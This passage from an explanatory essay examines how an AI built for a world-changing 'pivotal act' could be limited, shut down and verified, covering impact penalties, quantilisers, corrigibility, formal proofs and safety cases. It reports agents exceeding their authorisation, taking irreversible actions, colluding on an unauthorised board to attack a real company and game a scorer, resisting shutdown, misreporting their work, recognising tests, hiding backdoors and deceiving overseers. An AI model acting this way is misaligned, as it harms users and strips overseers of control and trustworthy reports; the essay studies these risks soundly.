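The makers could tell the AI to stop once it is 99% sure it has done the task. This permits a moderate plan but doesn't rule out an extreme one, since an extreme plan also reaches 99%. Arbital points out that such an AI could rewrite itself as one that maximises without limit, because that would satisfy the instruction too. Part of the AI can also have an open-ended goal when the main task doesn't. For example, a subprogram that frees up memory might keep trying to free more.

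### Listing what the AI must not do

Mickey could add penalties to the broom's instructions, such as losing ten points if it floods the workshop and a hundred if it hurts somebody. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has explained why such lists tend to fail. If a score depends on only some of the things an AI can change, the highest-scoring plan will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those.

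Suppose engineers ask an AI to build a fusion power station and remember to tell it to limit the radiation. They also have to think of toxic chemicals, waste heat, magnetic fields that damage electronics, and any small machines the AI builds for the construction and doesn't clean up. A list of limits protects people only from dangers the engineers have thought of, and the engineers are using the AI to find ideas they haven't had.

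Arbital's "conservatism" lists what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. An AI shown twenty burritos should make another that closely resembles them, and should cook it because that is how people made the others. Nobody then has to supply a poisonous burrito labelled as a bad example. This is promising for burritos, but there are no earlier pivotal acts for an AI to copy, and closely copying what people already do about AI risk would probably not be enough.

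### Penalising impact

It might be easier to make the AI avoid every large effect, so that nobody has to say which effects are bad. The AI would maximise

task score − λ × impact,

where λ sets how heavily impact counts. Somebody then has to define impact.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the situations the AI could still bring about after an action with those it could have brought about after doing nothing. Imagine a room with a vase, which is whole or broken, and a door, which is open or shut. While the vase is whole, the AI can reach all four combinations. Once it breaks the vase it can reach only two, so the impact is 0.5. Opening the door has an impact of 0, because the AI can shut it again. (The full measure also counts situations that take longer to reach.)

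Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the AI a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. In simplified form,

impact = average over extra goals of |ability after acting − ability after doing nothing|.

Suppose seizing a power station would raise an AI's ability to achieve each of two extra goals from 0.4 to 0.9, and leave its ability to achieve a third unchanged. The impact is the average change, (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Unlike relative reachability, which counts only losses, this measure also counts gains, so the AI has a reason not to collect power that its job doesn't require.

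Both methods have prevented needless damage in small simulated worlds, but a clever AI would have more ways round them. Arbital warns that it might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so they don't notice what it has done. It might also cancel out the good effects of its work, for instance by curing a patient and then making sure they die on the day they would have died anyway. Krakovna's and Turner's groups both remove the reason to cancel earlier effects by comparing each step with doing nothing from that moment on.

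A pivotal act is harder to allow under an impact penalty. If the AI's makers are right about the danger, doing nothing means that somebody builds an unaligned AGI and everyone dies. Compared with that outcome, a successful act has about as large an impact as anything could have. A heavy penalty would make the AI let the disaster happen, while a penalty light enough to permit the act would also permit a great deal of other damage. If saving humanity counts as 1,000 units of impact and destroying a city counts as 10, an AI with a limit of 1,000 could destroy 100 cities without exceeding it.

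The makers could penalise only unintended effects, but they would then have to specify which effects they intend. Stopping AGI everywhere would change share prices, elections, military plans and millions of careers. Deciding which of those changes are acceptable requires much of the knowledge of human values that a task AI was meant not to need.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

An AI that tries as hard as it can to minimise its impact is still searching for loopholes in the definition of impact. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which limits how hard the AI tries. In MIRI's 2015 summary of her paper, the designers start with a collection of ordinary actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The AI ranks these by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

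Suppose there are a million equally likely actions, and one of them is a disaster. With q = 0.01, the AI keeps 10,000. If the disaster is among them, its probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. In general, the AI discards all but a fraction *q* of the probability and scales up what is left, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

P(disaster) ≤ P(disaster among ordinary actions) ÷ q.

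Nobody has to know which action would be disastrous, or even be able to describe it. Taylor also showed that no other method gets more done with the same guarantee.

The same arithmetic limits the chance of success. Suppose an ordinary action has a 10^-9 chance of achieving the pivotal act and a 10^-6 chance of causing a disaster.

| q | Highest possible chance of success | Guaranteed limit on disaster |
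|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-9 | 10^-6 |
| 0.01 | 10^-7 | 10^-4 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 1% |
| 10^-6 | 0.1% | None |
| 10^-9 | 100% | None |

The AI is fairly safe with q = 0.01, but almost certain to fail. It might succeed with q = 10^-9, but the guaranteed limit on risk is then too high to be useful. The true risk could be much lower than this limit if few of the disastrous actions score well, but that is hard to rely on because extreme measures are so good at raising scores.

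To have at least a 50% chance of success, a project would need q to be no more than 2 × 10^-9. To also keep the risk of disaster below 1%, it would need fewer than one in 50 billion ordinary actions to cause a disaster, a rate 50,000 times lower than in the example.

Starting from better actions would make this much easier. If the civilisation supplied careful plans, of which 1% would work and one in a million would be disastrous, q = 0.02 could give a 50% chance of success with at most a 0.005% chance of disaster. But then the civilisation's experts would almost be able to choose a good plan themselves. Quantilising is useful when people are already close to solving a problem, and Yudkowsky's argument about weak acts is that they aren't close to solving this one.

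The guarantee also weakens when the AI makes many decisions. After ten decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be 10^10 times as likely as it was among ordinary sequences. A one-shot AI avoids this by choosing once, but it may need to choose to launch a superintelligent successor, which is hardly an ordinary action.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers where the ordinary actions would come from. A developer could train a language model on human writing, ask it how a good and capable person would do the job, and take the best of 1/q answers. For q = 10^-9, that means generating a billion answers to select one, which takes a lot of computation. Filtering so heavily would also favour unusual answers, including some that the model writes in the character of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. The post concludes that a quantiliser is more dangerous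 than the underlying model to about the same extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replied that a quantiliser is supposed to be safer than other kinds of AI when ordinary actions are safe and the job needs little filtering. Another added that if the harm missing from the score has no upper limit, there is no guarantee on expected harm.

A comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantiliser an open problem. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* looks for designs without a utility function, partly because its contributors doubt that maximising any such function could make an AGI behave morally.

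### The off switch

If none of these limits is reliable, the operators need to be able to stop the AI. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They imagined an AI that pursues one goal in normal operation and switches to another, shutting down safely, when somebody presses a button.

The AI then has a reason to control the button. If a full cauldron is worth 1 point and shutting down on command is worth 0, the broom will keep Mickey away from the button. If shutting down is worth 2, it will try to make him press it, perhaps by frightening him. The designers can add a correction so that the AI expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button.

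With the correction, the AI behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the wire to the button slows the AI down by 1%. Cutting the wire helps if nobody presses the button, and the correction makes up for any loss if somebody does, so the AI cuts it. The AI doesn't object to the button, but has no use for it. It might also build helpers that have no button. Soares and his colleagues wanted an AI that lets people press the button, doesn't try to influence them, and keeps the button working, but they didn't find a design that does all three.

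The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an AI can rank every pair of outcomes. If an AI is exactly indifferent between being shut down and getting result A, and prefers a slightly better result, A+, to A, then it must also prefer A+ to being shut down, so it will resist shutdown. But somebody might have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none after learning that the lawyer's salary is £100 higher. An AI with similar gaps in its preferences about shutdown wouldn't give anything up to prevent it, however good the alternative. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way.

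Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be the AI's only goal. The AI would fill the cauldron because its operators asked it to, and would have no goal that conflicted with their correcting it. Harms hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its flaws, so that small design mistakes would shrink over time. No one has yet defined the goal precisely.

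Yudkowsky expects any such property to break in a very capable AI, because an AI that can plan will notice that being switched off stops it from finishing almost any job. He compares training an AI to ignore this with teaching a system arithmetic and then getting it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. In *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a speaker describes tests in which models resisted shutdown. The resistance fell to zero once the testers told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. This gives some reason for optimism about models that follow instructions, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that maximises a formula.

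Pivotal acts create another problem for the off switch. Chip owners and governments would oppose the act, so an AI that let anybody stop it would fail on the first day. It has to resist everyone except its operators, and it has to recognise them even if somebody captures or impersonates them. Stopping halfway may also be dangerous. Arbital's abort button has to switch off both the AI and any machines it has released, but this would still leave half the world's chips destroyed and governments angry.

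### Tests the plan was not designed to pass

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Jeremy Gillen proposes making the AI check whether its goal contains a mistake. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Developers usually hold back some of their data when they train a neural network. If the network also does well on the held-back data, it has probably learned a real pattern.

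Gillen would do the same with goals by describing the desired result several times over. If the user wants coffee, the goal might be hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The designers also write a separate list of conditions that any sensible plan would satisfy: the building uses a normal amount of energy, there are no loud noises, the number of people in the house stays the same, and the coffee comes from the cupboard. The AI plans for the goal alone. If the plan also satisfies the other conditions, the goal was probably well written. If it violates some of them, the plan exploits a loophole, and the AI shuts down.

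An AI that knew about the check could plan around it, so Gillen makes the check part of the AI's goal, which becomes "get the coffee if that goal was correctly written, otherwise shut down". The AI works out what it would have planned without knowing about the check, then tests that plan. It needs the true result to choose what to do, so it has no more reason to cheat than a patient has to tamper with a blood test that will determine their treatment. As a precaution, shutting down scores higher than getting the coffee. An AI that found a way to rig the test would therefore rig it to fail and then shut down, so it would be useless but harmless.

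A commenter thought this would block clever solutions along with harmful ones, because people call a surprising plan clever if they like the result and a loophole if they don't. Gillen answered that the conditions should include only things people really want, such as avoiding loud noises, and leave out things nobody minds, such as which kettle the AI uses. Another commenter argued that an AI with a complete ranking of outcomes would always have some reason to influence the test, and recommended leaving gaps in its preferences, as Thornley does. Gillen admits it could be very hard to make an advanced AI treat the test's result as a fact to discover rather than something to change. Designers could also spoil the test by rewriting the goal until it passed.

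This proposal fits CCS fairly well because the civilisation would write the goal as code and have centuries to think of conditions. The conditions for a pivotal act might include a stable world population, open hospitals, normal harvests and no use of nuclear weapons. These would rule out an act that killed everyone, but might allow one that gradually made people dependent on the AI, unless somebody had thought to measure dependence.

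### Limiting the means

All these methods are meant to keep the AI from changing much, but a pivotal act has to change the whole world permanently. An AI cautious enough to be safe will often be too cautious to perform the act.

Limiting how the AI works, rather than how much it achieves, avoids part of the conflict. An AI with few resources could still have a large effect, as a mathematician can with a pencil. It could have a fixed budget and fixed computing power, and be banned from copying itself or building machines that reproduce. Arbital proposes that it ask its users before developing new technology or taking new resources. Taylor's paper suggests a similar approach for quantilisers. Under this approach, which MIRI calls "targeted impact", the AI has to keep its impact low only within a specified area and can have large effects elsewhere.

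How well this limit works depends on the act. An AI that designs brain-scanning equipment only has to produce drawings, and people can build the equipment and decide what to do with it. An AI that polices every chip factory has to act directly in the world, and its opponents will exploit any rule it can't break.

People could also approve each plan before the AI carries it out. A commenter on Arbital's list suggests this for nearly every problem listed. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn what they reject. To make the plans easier to check, the operators could ask for one component at a time and have other AIs review it too. They could also occasionally insert an obviously sabotaged component to keep the reviewers alert, just as airports add a picture of a gun to the X-ray of an ordinary bag.

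The same discussion describes a real experiment in which researchers taught a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to make that happen. The robot held the block some distance from the slot, where it looked to the cameras as if it was in the slot. The researchers apparently fixed this by giving the robot information about the position of its joints. Someone reviewing a superintelligence's plan could be like someone who has only the camera view and can't stand next to the robot. Yudkowsky compares it with showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could inspect every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they have never heard of.

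### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Companies now give AI agents jobs with limits on what they may do, and evidence is growing about how well agents respect those limits. All of it comes from trained language models, whose limits are mostly written instructions. The simulated civilisation's AI would have its limits in the formula it maximised, so the failures of today's agents don't show that its limits would fail. But anyone who attempted a pivotal act in the next few years would almost certainly use a trained model.

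In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Its reports of what it had done were also less accurate than its predecessor's. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing tasks without giving up early, and Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within limits. This is the same problem as the broom's, since an agent that does whatever it takes to finish is useful only until it reaches something it should leave alone.

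The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents were supposed to work separately but communicated through an unauthorised message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had spent days trying to get the test's scoring system to accept cheating.

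About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). One agent noted that the action was outside its intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were already doing it. It had understood the limit, so a clearer instruction might not have helped. The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar reasoning when it tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes judged an action to be outside its scope but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Those tests were simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, and the model may have realised it was in a simulation.

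AI agents show the same behaviour on a smaller scale in everyday jobs. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a man in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent had already done so by cancelling the booking of the person in first place, and it couldn't reverse the cancellation. ITWeb also reports a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which examined more than 183,000 published conversations and found 698 incidents in which AI systems had acted against their users' intentions or concealed what they had done. People tend to publish the conversations that surprise them, so the study doesn't show how common such incidents are.

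Controlled tests have measured how often AI agents exceed their authorisation, though the rates depend heavily on the test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four models in 24 configurations on tasks based on documented cases. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) offered each agent a tempting but forbidden shortcut alongside a permitted way to finish the job. More capable models took the shortcut more often, and the most capable did so in 43% to 61% of runs. If this pattern continues, a model capable enough for a pivotal act would be among the most likely to exceed its limits, unless developers find a way to train the tendency out.

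Asking the user first seems to help a little. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The true benefit could be smaller, because agents may have consulted the user more often on tasks where they were going to behave well anyway. Even if asking accounts for the whole difference, the agents that asked still exceeded their authorisation in about one run in seven, and the AI in the civilisation's message would have only one run.

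## Checking the design before its only run

Suppose the code has arrived from the simulation. The notes with it promise that the AI will stop unaligned AGI everywhere, keep its goal through a thousand rewrites and then let its operators switch it off. Nobody can take back the run if the notes are wrong, so the recipients need to find out beforehand. They could check four things:

1. The code runs.
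2. The proof that comes with it is valid.
3. The theorem it proves is the property they want.
4. The world matches the theorem's assumptions.

A computer can do most of the work for the first two, but the other two depend on what people want and what the world is like, which nobody can find out by checking a proof.

Suppose you order a program that sorts lists of names, and it comes with a valid proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. The program returns an empty list whatever you give it. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the theorem is true, but it should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. The supplier adds this condition and sends a new program with a new valid proof, but the new theorem assumes that every name starts with a capital letter. Your list includes "de Souza", which the program puts after "Zhang" because computers commonly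 rank all capital letters before all small ones.

### A kernel with a proof

Programmers have proved a real and fairly complicated program correct. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification allows. If their assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, even when malicious programs are running on it.

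The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, including about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof leaves out. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that the 200,000 lines of proof would fill about 3,500 A4 pages. Ordinary use had uncovered 16 faults in the C code before proof work on that code began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

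At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. A civilisation of 100 million people could easily spare that, and the recipients wouldn't have to repeat it, because a computer can check a finished proof with little human help.

They should use their own checker, since one that came in the message could approve anything. Even then, a superintelligent sender might find an obscure fault in the checker and use it to pass off a false proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a mistake in the checker is very unlikely, and anyone worried about the proof should worry about its assumptions instead, but the people who wrote that proof weren't trying to fool the checker. Several teams could reduce the risk by writing small checkers of their own after the message arrived, so that the sender had no chance to study them.

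The proof also has to be about the right program. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, points out that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns their system. The civilisation could provide that reason by writing the whole program into the theorem, bit for bit.

### Reading the theorem

Klein and colleagues accept an imagined cynic's objection that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can analyse it more easily.

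Understanding a formal specification still isn't easy. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. If the time grew in proportion to length, a specification a thousand times as long would take one expert about 20 years.

The specification of a pivotal act could well be that long. seL4's specification describes things like memory and messages between programs, but the civilisation's specification would have to define what an AGI is, what counts as preventing one and what the AI must leave alone, perhaps in terms its scholars had developed over centuries.

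The recipients could test the definitions on examples. If "nobody comes to harm" is true of a world where everybody is in a coma, they have found a mistake. Such tests would expose mistakes as blatant as the empty list. But they cover only the situations the recipients think of, and the AI may create others.

### When the machine differs from the model

A proof about software applies to a mathematical model of a computer, and the real computer may do things the model leaves out. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks. Many proofs assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but researchers found that they could change a cell by accessing its neighbours repeatedly and very quickly. The proofs were still valid, but some became much less useful.

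Murray and van Oorschot also describe a formal model of ARM processors that runs to about 7,000 lines. According to ARM's manual, some instructions produce an unknown value that can vary from moment to moment, but the model represents this value as a fixed constant. Someone using the model could therefore validly prove that such an instruction gives the same result every time, even though a real chip might not behave that way. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this affects the security properties people have actually proved with the model, but noticing the difference required reading the definitions very closely.

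People who attack computers look for such differences. An AI might exploit one without any hostile intent, just to raise its score.

seL4's assumptions fit on a page. They include working hardware, correct start-up code and about 340 lines of correct low-level code in the ARM version. The assumptions behind a pivotal act would have to cover chip factories, armies and the behaviour of governments that had just learned what the AI was doing.

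### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should still give mathematical guarantees for powerful AIs. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability of harm. For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would include how voltages respond to switching, and the specification might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major blackout each year. The verifier would then show that the AI meets this limit, provided the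 world model is accurate.

The world model has to include every effect that matters for safety. Where people aren't sure what could happen, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. That seems reasonable for a power grid, but it makes a pivotal act very hard to approve. If the model allows for a government that responds to the act with nuclear weapons, the verifier can't rule out a nuclear war. Leaving out that possibility would make the guarantee mean little, because it wouldn't cover the risk of a nuclear response.

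Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats involve systems too complicated to model this precisely, such as human bodies and societies. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Mayer's exercise, because the applicant knows the laws of physics and the state of the world. But the applicant would still have to define harm in terms of particles.

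ARIA, a research agency funded by the British government, has supported work on this approach since 2024, originally under Dalrymple. One aim was to persuade countries to allow powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems for the task, because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. By then, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

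By May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, its current director, judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. Formal verification has a good record in computer security. In an earlier American project, verified components such as seL4 withstood testers' sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard.

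ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, but the programme now concentrates on proving things about what AIs produce, mainly software, rather than on restricting the AIs themselves. This could help the recipients of the civilisation's message with the second of their four checks. Ammann expects that as AIs take over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

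### A sender with more time to think

The discussion so far has assumed that any flaw in the design is an honest mistake. A civilisation that wanted to mislead the recipients would be much harder to catch, and it would have had thousands of years to prepare.

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, people on Earth see stars flicker once a second in a pattern that turns out to be a picture. Ten years later they receive another. Between pictures they have plenty of time to work out the physics of the world sending the messages, and they conclude that they live in a simulation. After thousands of years they realise that the aliens running it are trying to teach them a word for "rock".

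The people decide that the aliens are dangerous because they are both very powerful and very stupid, so they pretend to be stupid too. Once they persuade the aliens to give them internet access, they read the aliens' science and message protein-making laboratories from hacked servers. They then trick someone into mixing some vials, which produces tiny machines that the people control, and the aliens never suspect anything. From the first exchange of messages, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

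The story isn't evidence that such a plan would work, since Yudkowsky decided how it would end. Some readers also doubt that anyone could learn so much from a few pictures, though the civilisation in CCS would start with Wikipedia and founders who grew up in our world.

The civilisation's one disadvantage would be that it sends a single message and gets no reply, whereas the people in the story can watch how the aliens react and adjust their behaviour. But it has much less persuading to do, because the applicant started the simulation to run the code that comes back.

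Even careful testers could miss something hidden in the code. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that somebody can build a secret trigger into a neural network and make it as hard to find as a cipher is to break. The network could then pass every test the recipients ran and still behave differently on one particular input.

*Malware from Space* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a paper on signals from extraterrestrials, which concludes that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty and that a cautious recipient would have to destroy it. Schneier, a computer security expert, thought people were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs. In CCS the two dangers could be the same, since the message is supposed to contain an AI.

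The recipients could ask for a textbook instead of code. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that worked, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. With a textbook, the recipients would understand what they were building and could test each idea separately. A hostile author could still include a subtle mistake, but readers would have to miss it while trying to understand and use the ideas.

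### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. For example, an engineer with a test stand can find out which of two jet engines produces more thrust without having designed either.

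Wentworth, who opposes outsourcing alignment research to AIs, denies the general rule that work is easier to check than to produce. The rule certainly holds less well when the author is trying to deceive the checker. In the Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, programmers competed to write short programs that looked innocent to a careful reader but did something malicious.

Much of this disagreement depends on what people have to check. A sound proof checker rejects any invalid step, even if the author is dishonest, so checking a proof is far easier than finding one. An engine can't deliberately hide a fault during a test. But the recipients have no checker for whether a theorem captures the property they want, and they can't measure how an AI behaves with the power to take over the world until it has that power.

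### The first critical try

The recipients could test the design by running a weakened version of the AI or confining it to a building with no outside connection. In his argument about the first critical try, Yudkowsky says such tests can't show whether the AI will be safe when it performs the pivotal act. An AI that couldn't defeat its operators is safe to test, but the AI that performs the pivotal act could defeat them. A misaligned AI that understands its situation has a good reason to cooperate until it would win a conflict with its operators. So the most important failure may first appear when nobody can correct it.

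In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that present techniques aren't on course to deliver even an AI that could be relied on not to kill literally everyone. That standard doesn't require certainty or perfect values. He and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they compare the problem with launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach once something goes wrong in space.

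Christiano agreed in 2022 that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn a lot before it by creating small versions of the expected failures and testing which remedies work, as researchers do in other fields. He thought the lack of retries made the problem much harder for institutions than for science, because a company can ignore the warnings and build a powerful AI without having solved the problems.

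The events of summer 2026 gave some support to both. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. A weaker system had revealed a problem, and the company responded. But the company had also admitted that its safety rules were out of date, and its next planned model still didn't reliably stay within its limits.

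Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, thought its argument relied on a sudden leap in AI abilities that the book didn't defend. If AIs improve gradually, people can learn from each one before they build the next. Max Harms replied that even if progress is gradual, one AI will be the first that is able to take over, and nobody will have seen how it behaves in that position.

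Harms is right that some AI will be the first whose resistance would succeed. How alarming this is depends on how much that AI differs from the one before it. If the two are nearly identical, tests on the earlier one are good evidence of the later one's abilities and habits, but not of what it will do once resistance would succeed. Under CCS, the recipients would have no similar earlier AI to learn from, because they would go straight from today's systems to something that a civilisation had worked on for thousands of years. They would do better if the civilisation sent ten versions, from weak to strong.

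Mayer's applicant could also test the AI in a simulation first. The unlimited computer could copy the whole Earth, run the AI there and show the next thousand years. The copy would have to leave out the computer itself, since no finite calculation can simulate a machine of unlimited power, and the AI might look for the computer to work out whether its world was the copy. The applicant could remove this difference by destroying the computer before the real run. But only the real applicant would remember having watched the simulation, and the AI might notice that. The test would also subject billions of copied people to whatever the AI did.

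### Tests that an AI can recognise

Today's developers can't copy the Earth, and their models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study's comparison group.

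Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act secretly against their users' or developers' wishes. The rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments suggested that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Testers had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, since it may have realised that their simulations weren't real.

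A small calculation shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI is misaligned, and a test catches 90% of misaligned AIs. If the AI passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

Now suppose that a misaligned AI recognises the test nine times in ten and behaves perfectly when it does. The test then catches only 9% of misaligned AIs, and the chance after a pass is

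(0.2 × 0.91) ÷ (0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8) ≈ 19%.

If the AI recognised the test, the recipients would learn almost nothing from the result. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the AI recognised every version for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues also think it is hard to rule out such an AI by testing alone, which is one of their main arguments for using a world model.

### Safety cases

Since neither proofs nor tests settle the question alone, the recipients would need an argument that combines them. Engineers call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers break the main claim into smaller claims and give the evidence for each, so that a critic can see where to attack it.

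*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that an AI is safe: that it can't cause a catastrophe, that its operators' controls would prevent one, that it could cause one but wouldn't, and that credible AI advisers say it is safe.

The first argument isn't available because the civilisation's AI is meant to be able to overpower every rival project. The second is weak because an AI that has to act all over the world against determined opponents can't stay in a sealed laboratory. The third depends on everything the proofs and tests were supposed to establish. Most recipients would probably rely on the fourth, with simulated people in place of the AI advisers, and its strength would depend on how good their reasons were for trusting those people.

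A safety case can also make people too confident. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the aircraft's long record that it was safe anyway. The recipients of the message would also be tempted to assume that their design was safe, since they would already have put a lot of work into the plan and might believe they had little time left.

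### Multiplying the requirements

Somebody has to turn all this into an estimate of whether the plan will work. CCS has seven broad requirements, from an act that would be enough to a legitimate decision to carry it out. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is

0.9^7 ≈ 48%.

At 70% each it is only about 8%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can be badly misleading. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get 2%, but Trump won. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

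Multiplying the separate chances can mislead because the requirements usually aren't independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the civilisation turns out wise and honest. If it does, each requirement has a 95% chance of holding, and otherwise each has a 32.5% chance. Every requirement still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all seven hold is about 42%, instead of the 8% it would be if they were independent. Anyone who multiplies should therefore ask how likely each requirement is if the earlier ones have held.

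Some requirements can also be met in more than one way. If inspecting the code doesn't give the recipients enough confidence, a dress rehearsal might. If two independent methods each have a 70% chance of working, there is a 91% chance that at least one works.

How someone divides up a plan also affects its estimated chance of success. If a requirement with a 90% chance of being met is split into two independent, equally likely parts, each part should have a chance of about 95%. Someone who still gives each item 90% as the list grows can make any plan look hopeless by adding items.

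| How the seven requirements relate | At 90% each | At 70% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 8% |
| All hold or fail together | 90% | 70% |
| They conflict as much as possible | 30% | 0% |
| Each has two independent ways to hold | 93% | 52% |
| Split into 14, with the same chance for each part | 23% | 0.7% |

The row for conflicting requirements matters because some of the requirements in CCS conflict. An AI forceful enough to stop every rival project is less likely to stay within its limits, so simply multiplying the probabilities of those two requirements may overestimate the chance of meeting both.

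Mayer asked for a plan that saves the world with very high probability. For all seven requirements to hold with even 99% probability, each would need a probability of about 99.86%, assuming they are independent. A valid proof could give that much confidence in a statement about code, but none of the seven requirements is only about code.

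## Deciding who may run it

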